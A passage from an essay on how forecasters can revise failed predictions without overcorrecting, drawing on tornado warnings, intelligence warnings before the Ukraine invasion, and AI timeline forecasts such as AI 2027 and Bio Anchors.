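The evidence is mixed. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) studied residents of the southeastern United States and found that neither a county's share of false alarms nor the number of tornado warnings predicted whether people took protective action. Residents who believed false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter. But *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in places with a higher share of false alarms.

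The two studies measured different things, which may explain the conflict. People can overstate how carefully they respond to warnings, a problem casualty figures don't have. But false alarms may be common where tornadoes are hard to detect, and late or missing warnings there could cause some of the extra deaths.

Neither result shows overcorrection, because some loss of trust is reasonable when most warnings are false. Lim and colleagues found that residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, so if anything they trusted them too much. People may respond differently to warnings about AI, because acting on one can be very expensive and it may take decades to find out whether it was necessary. Sheltering from a tornado takes little effort, and residents soon learn whether the warning was right.

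### The warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine

The American warnings about Ukraine in 2021 and 2022 were more like AI warnings, since they concerned a rare event and outsiders couldn't fully check them. From November 2021 the United States told its allies that Russia might be preparing a large invasion, and over the next three months it released much of its intelligence to the public. Several European governments doubted that Russia would invade, but it did so on 24 February 2022.

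Iraq certainly came up in the discussion. At a State Department briefing on 3 February, the Associated Press reporter Matt Lee demanded evidence for an American claim about Russian plans and said he remembered the weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Two weeks later Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, acknowledged at the UN Security Council that some people were questioning the warnings because earlier American intelligence had proved wrong. Both men spoke before the invasion, so hindsight didn't shape what they said.

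But this doesn't show that the memory of Iraq determined what governments believed. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told Le Monde in March 2022 that French intelligence had expected the cost of conquering Ukraine to deter Russia. Analysts could have misjudged Russia this way without thinking about Iraq. And the memory didn't stop the British government from publicly supporting the American warnings, even though Britain had made much the same mistake about Iraq and had fought in the war.

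Some doubt about the warnings was reasonable after Iraq, because they came from the same intelligence agencies. Iraq should have cast little doubt on the claim that Russia was massing troops, which anyone could check in commercial satellite photographs. It could reasonably have cast more doubt on the claim that Vladimir Putin intended to use them, because that claim depended more on secret sources. A government that dismissed both claims because of Iraq would have overcorrected, but there is little public evidence that any did so mainly for that reason.

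## How to correct a forecast without overcorrecting

Forecasters who have just been wrong are badly placed to judge how much to change, because the failure is fresh and other people are asking about it. They can avoid some of this by making most of the decisions in advance. A sensible procedure has five steps:

1. Record the forecast with its probability, date and conditions.
2. Write down how far each possible outcome would move it.
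3. When the outcome arrives, find which assumption failed.
4. Revise that assumption and recompute the forecast, instead of shifting the final answer by feel.
5. Compare the result with a no-change forecast and a simple trend.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Written records protect against faulty memories, such as Sencer and Millar's memory of their own swine flu memo. Probability theory supports deciding in advance how far to move a forecast, and the XPT results support comparing it with simple forecasts. The advice to revise assumptions instead of answers rests on a few cases, and nobody has tested it in an experiment like the card experiments.

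### Before the outcome

Forecasters should write down the conditions their forecasts depend on, because even close colleagues can assume different ones. Before August 2026, some of the AI Futures Project's forecasters assumed that governments would not slow AI down, although the group's supplementary material implied that its dates allowed for a slowdown. If a pause had delayed AGI, nobody could have said whether those forecasts had failed.

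Recording a probability with each prediction is just as important. The annual State of AI Report grades its own predictions in public. Of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. A 48% success rate would be about right for predictions made with 50% confidence but far too low for predictions made with 90%.

A forecaster can also say beforehand what would change her mind. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades an essay that predicted AGI by 2027, lists the evidence that would reverse each of its verdicts. With probabilities, she can even check her plans for overcorrection. Suppose a result has probability $q$, and she would forecast $p_{\text{yes}}$ if it happened and $p_{\text{no}}$ if it didn't. Her present forecast should be the weighted average:

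$$p = q\,p_{\text{yes}} + (1-q)\,p_{\text{no}}$$

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 40% chance, and gives AI a 30% chance of passing some demanding test next year. If a pass would raise her AGI forecast to 60%, a fail should lower it to about 31%, so that the two forecasts, weighted by the chance of each result, average 40%. If she expects to drop to 15% after a fail, the weighted average is only 28.5%, so either she is planning to overcorrect or her present forecast is too high.

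### Rescaling AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a future in which AI automated programming around the start of 2027 and became superintelligent by the end of that year. It included many dated numbers, so readers could measure how far reality had fallen behind. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, the AI Futures Project put it at 70–90%.

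The group then stretched the scenario's dates to match:

$$\text{new date} = \text{start} + \frac{\text{old date} - \text{start}}{\text{pace}}$$

The scenario came out in April 2025 (2025.25), and the calculation puts the automated coder at 2027.0, 1.75 years later. At 75% of the pace, those 1.75 years become 2.33, which moves the date to 2027.58, or about the end of July 2027. A pace of 90% gives March 2027, and 70% gives October. Kokotajlo also considered 60%, which gives early 2028.

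The August formula assumes that the pace stays constant. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and allowing for this moved the start of the takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2028. The formula leaves out that adjustment and any further speed-up from AI doing AI research, which surprised the group in November.

The method also needs a single figure for the pace, which forecasters can calculate in several ways. In February, averages over categories of prediction gave 58–66%, but the median of the 15 individual predictions was 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. That is a good reason, but the choice can move the formula's date for the automated coder by 11 months, from April 2028 at 58% to May 2027 at 84%. Forecasters should choose the averaging method before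 they see the results, because otherwise they can pick whichever correction they like.

The same goes for the list of predictions. In August the group dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions as too old. One was that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85%. It rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. Dropping a miss like that raises the measured pace, so the improvement since February may partly reflect the change in the list.

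A rescaled date can also be far off if the failed assumption wasn't about speed. The AI blog Second Thoughts objected that AI's boost to research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, and that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. Putting 17% into the formula would move the forecast for the automated coder to 2035. But the AI Futures Project explained that its starting estimate had been too high, because it was written before METR found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. By late 2025 the boost was about what the group had assumed for early 2025. If the starting point was the only error, the right correction is a delay of less than a year.

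The group said its biggest predictive error was about public attention to AI, not AI's abilities. The survey it had chosen showed no progress, but the group believed that AI had become much more prominent and wondered whether it should have picked a better measure. Perhaps it should have, though people tend to question a measure only when it goes against them. It is safer to let the failed grade stand and choose a better measure for the next forecast. Leaving public attention out of the date calculation would be reasonable, since it has little direct effect on how fast AI improves.

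In the scenario, the Chinese government also brings the country's AI projects together and gives high priority to acquiring computing power by mid-2026. The group said this had apparently not happened, and graded it in words instead of including it in the pace. It had too little data to grade a related prediction about the leading Chinese company's computing budget. However, the scenario put Chinese developers about six months behind the American leaders, and the real gap was about seven. The failed assumption was about government policy, so anyone using the scenario to think about an arms race should revise that assumption and keep the estimate of the gap.

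Rescaling had little effect on Kokotajlo's final forecast. He relied mainly on the group's model and moved his date one month earlier to account for the 75% figure. Making only a small adjustment seems right, particularly because 2027 was the group's most likely year for AGI, not its median. A stretched version of the scenario is still one possible future, and it provides little evidence about how likely the others are.

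### The danger of a fixed adjustment

Suppose a forecaster noticed in late 2024 that the forecasts of 2022 were coming in too low, and decided to add ten percentage points to every benchmark forecast. Applied to the median forecasts in the AI Digest survey, her rule would have had these results:

| Benchmark | Median forecast | With 10 points added | Outcome | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
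| Cybench | 62% | 72% | 82% | 20 to 10 points |
| OSWorld | 60% | 70% | 72.6% | 12.6 to 2.6 points |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 50% | 40.7% | 0.7 to 9.3 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 98% | 80.9% | 7.1 to 17.1 points |

The average error falls only slightly, from 10.1 points to 9.8. Outside the benchmarks, raising every forecast by a quarter would have improved the forecast of AI companies' revenue but made the forecast of public concern even worse.

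The rule fails because it corrects a mistake that other forecasters made. The AI Digest respondents were much more optimistic about AI than the superforecasters of 2022, so most of their benchmark forecasts didn't need raising. The rule also ignores the details of each question. Epoch AI found that the models it had run on SWE-bench Verified had together solved only 87% of the problems, so to score 98%, a single model would have had to solve many problems that none of them had solved.

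Todd corrected his own forecasts more carefully. In August 2025 he predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He traced his errors to two assumptions. He had often set his forecasts halfway between the fast trend since 2024 and the slower one before it. He had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as equal to a rise from 10% to 12%, when a rise from 10% to 20% is a better match.

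Todd reports that his forecasts became more accurate after he fixed both mistakes. This is encouraging, but he is only one person and he graded his own forecasts. He also thinks his forecast of AI companies' revenue for the end of 2026 may now be too high.

### What went wrong with biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a report that used biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train AGI. Its "anchors" included the computing capacity of the human brain and all the computation done by animal brains during evolution. Cotra combined several such guesses, then estimated that AI developers would have that much computation around the 2050s. By 2022 she had moved her own estimate to 2040.

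In the 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander looked for the error in the Bio Anchors forecast. He found that the strange anchors, which had attracted much of the criticism, had little effect. The highest and lowest roughly cancelled out, and keeping only the most plausible one hardly changed the result.

The main problem with Cotra's model was the growth rate of effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently researchers use it. Alexander, drawing on a 2025 review by John Crox, reports that Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the gap came from better algorithms. She had expected them to make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but they made it about 3 times as efficient.

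A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Alexander describes the distance to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of $10^{12}$. If effective compute grows by a constant factor $g$ each year, crossing that distance takes

$$\frac{12}{\log_{10} g}$$

years. At 3.6-fold growth that is about 22 years, and at 10.7-fold it is about 12. Correcting only the algorithms raises growth to about 8.3-fold and gives 13 years, so this one input accounts for most of the difference. The calculation is too simple to reproduce Cotra's own date, because she considered a wide range of distances.

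Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. She then lowered the rate because she thought progress might be faster on narrow, well-defined tasks than on general ones. Later research found that algorithms had improved faster on difficult tasks, where there was more left to discover. Her adjustment therefore went the wrong way, though the rate would have been much too low without it.

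Cotra had said that she had researched this input least. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research later criticised her model as overconfident because it used single values for such inputs instead of ranges. The model gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving as early as today's median forecasts. If she had varied each input across a plausible range, she might have found which one most needed more research. Forecasters can do this before a forecast fails, and it takes little effort.

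It's less certain that the 2050s forecast for AGI is too late. When Crox put the new growth figures into a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, the date for AGI came out at 2030. AGI hasn't arrived, so Alexander checks that result against current opinion, and he isn't a neutral judge because he co-wrote AI 2027. The 2050s date has fallen out of favour, but it hasn't failed a test against data as the original growth rates did. Moving every compute-based forecast 20 years earlier would now be an overcorrection, since newer models already use the faster rates.

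### Recomputing a complicated model

Finding the failed assumption is harder when a model has many assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. Changing one of those 33 could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. With that much freedom, a forecaster can choose a date by intuition and then adjust the inputs until the model produces that date.

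The AI Futures Project's April 2026 update shows both good practice and the risk of overcorrecting. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4, based on new measurements, a change that others can easily check. He also cut the 80% horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one because a new model had impressed him, which is close to adjusting the forecast by feel. At one doubling every four months, that cut brings the forecast date for an automated coder forward by about six months.

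In November, Lifland and colleagues used a more disciplined method for one of their forecasts. They kept the model's assumptions and applied Bayes' rule to the whole model, discarding every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. In the remaining futures, the median date for AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers was February 2027. But the model gave a very low probability to a speed-up as large as METR's estimate, so the result depends on its most extreme futures. The group could not establish why the model had been wrong, and if its structure is faulty, filtering the simulations won't fix it.

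Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people reacted too strongly to METR's findings. His best point is that the findings concern the automation of AI research, while many people with long timelines doubt a later step, from automated research to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. The findings give those people little reason to change their view of that step. People who had doubted that AI could speed up research at all should change their forecasts much more.

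Tadepalli also thinks that extra computing power for experiments explains much of the speed-up. If that computing power grew at twice its usual rate, one model implies that this alone would make progress 1.24 times as fast. But he infers the faster growth from what would have been sensible for Anthropic to do, not from a measurement. Until someone measures it, a forecaster should give some weight to both explanations.

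### Checking against simple forecasts

Forecasters should still compare a corrected forecast with the no-change and trend formulas, which individual XPT participants failed to beat. Neither formula is always best. In the AI Digest survey, assuming no change would have beaten the median forecast of public concern about technology, but it would have been badly wrong on every benchmark.

The AI Futures Project built a simple trend to compare with its main model. In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, an excess of 1 over normal speed, and that this excess was doubling every five months. He also estimated that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up, an excess of 19. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in about May 2028, six months after his overall median.

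A forecaster should be able to explain such a difference. The full model assumes that growth speeds up as AI automates more of the work, so anyone who doubts that assumption should prefer a later date. But the simple trend is also weak, because its date depends on the assumed doubling time. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, it also gives November 2027.

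### Decisions in stages

Institutions can limit the damage from a wrong forecast by making decisions in stages, rather than all at once as the US government did in March 1976. A ministry worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks could pay for backups and monitoring now, prepare emergency measures without using them, and set a date for deciding on anything more expensive. For each stage, it should write down the probability that would justify going ahead and the evidence that would make it stop. Fixed dates also make it less likely that one dramatic incident or embarrassing false alarm will determine the policy.

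Waiting only works if there is enough time left to complete the later stages, and in 1976 Sencer doubted there would be. An institution should therefore work out how long each measure takes and set the decision date early enough to complete it. If a measure can't wait, the institution may have to act on a forecast it expects to revise. The support for staged decisions comes mainly from the swine flu campaign and the later preparations for bird flu, so this is sensible advice more than a tested method.

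The institution should also review the forecast and the decision separately, preferably with different people, because people who have to defend an expensive decision have a motive to defend the forecast behind it too. Those reviewing the forecast should ask whether the probability was reasonable on the evidence available at the time. Those reviewing the decision should ask whether the action made sense given that probability and the costs.

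Separate reviews of the forecast and the plan can reach opposite verdicts. They would for the swine flu campaign, where most advisers' probabilities were reasonable but the government's early promise was not. If a single review had blamed the forecasters for that promise, they might have lowered their next forecast even though the plan was what needed correcting.
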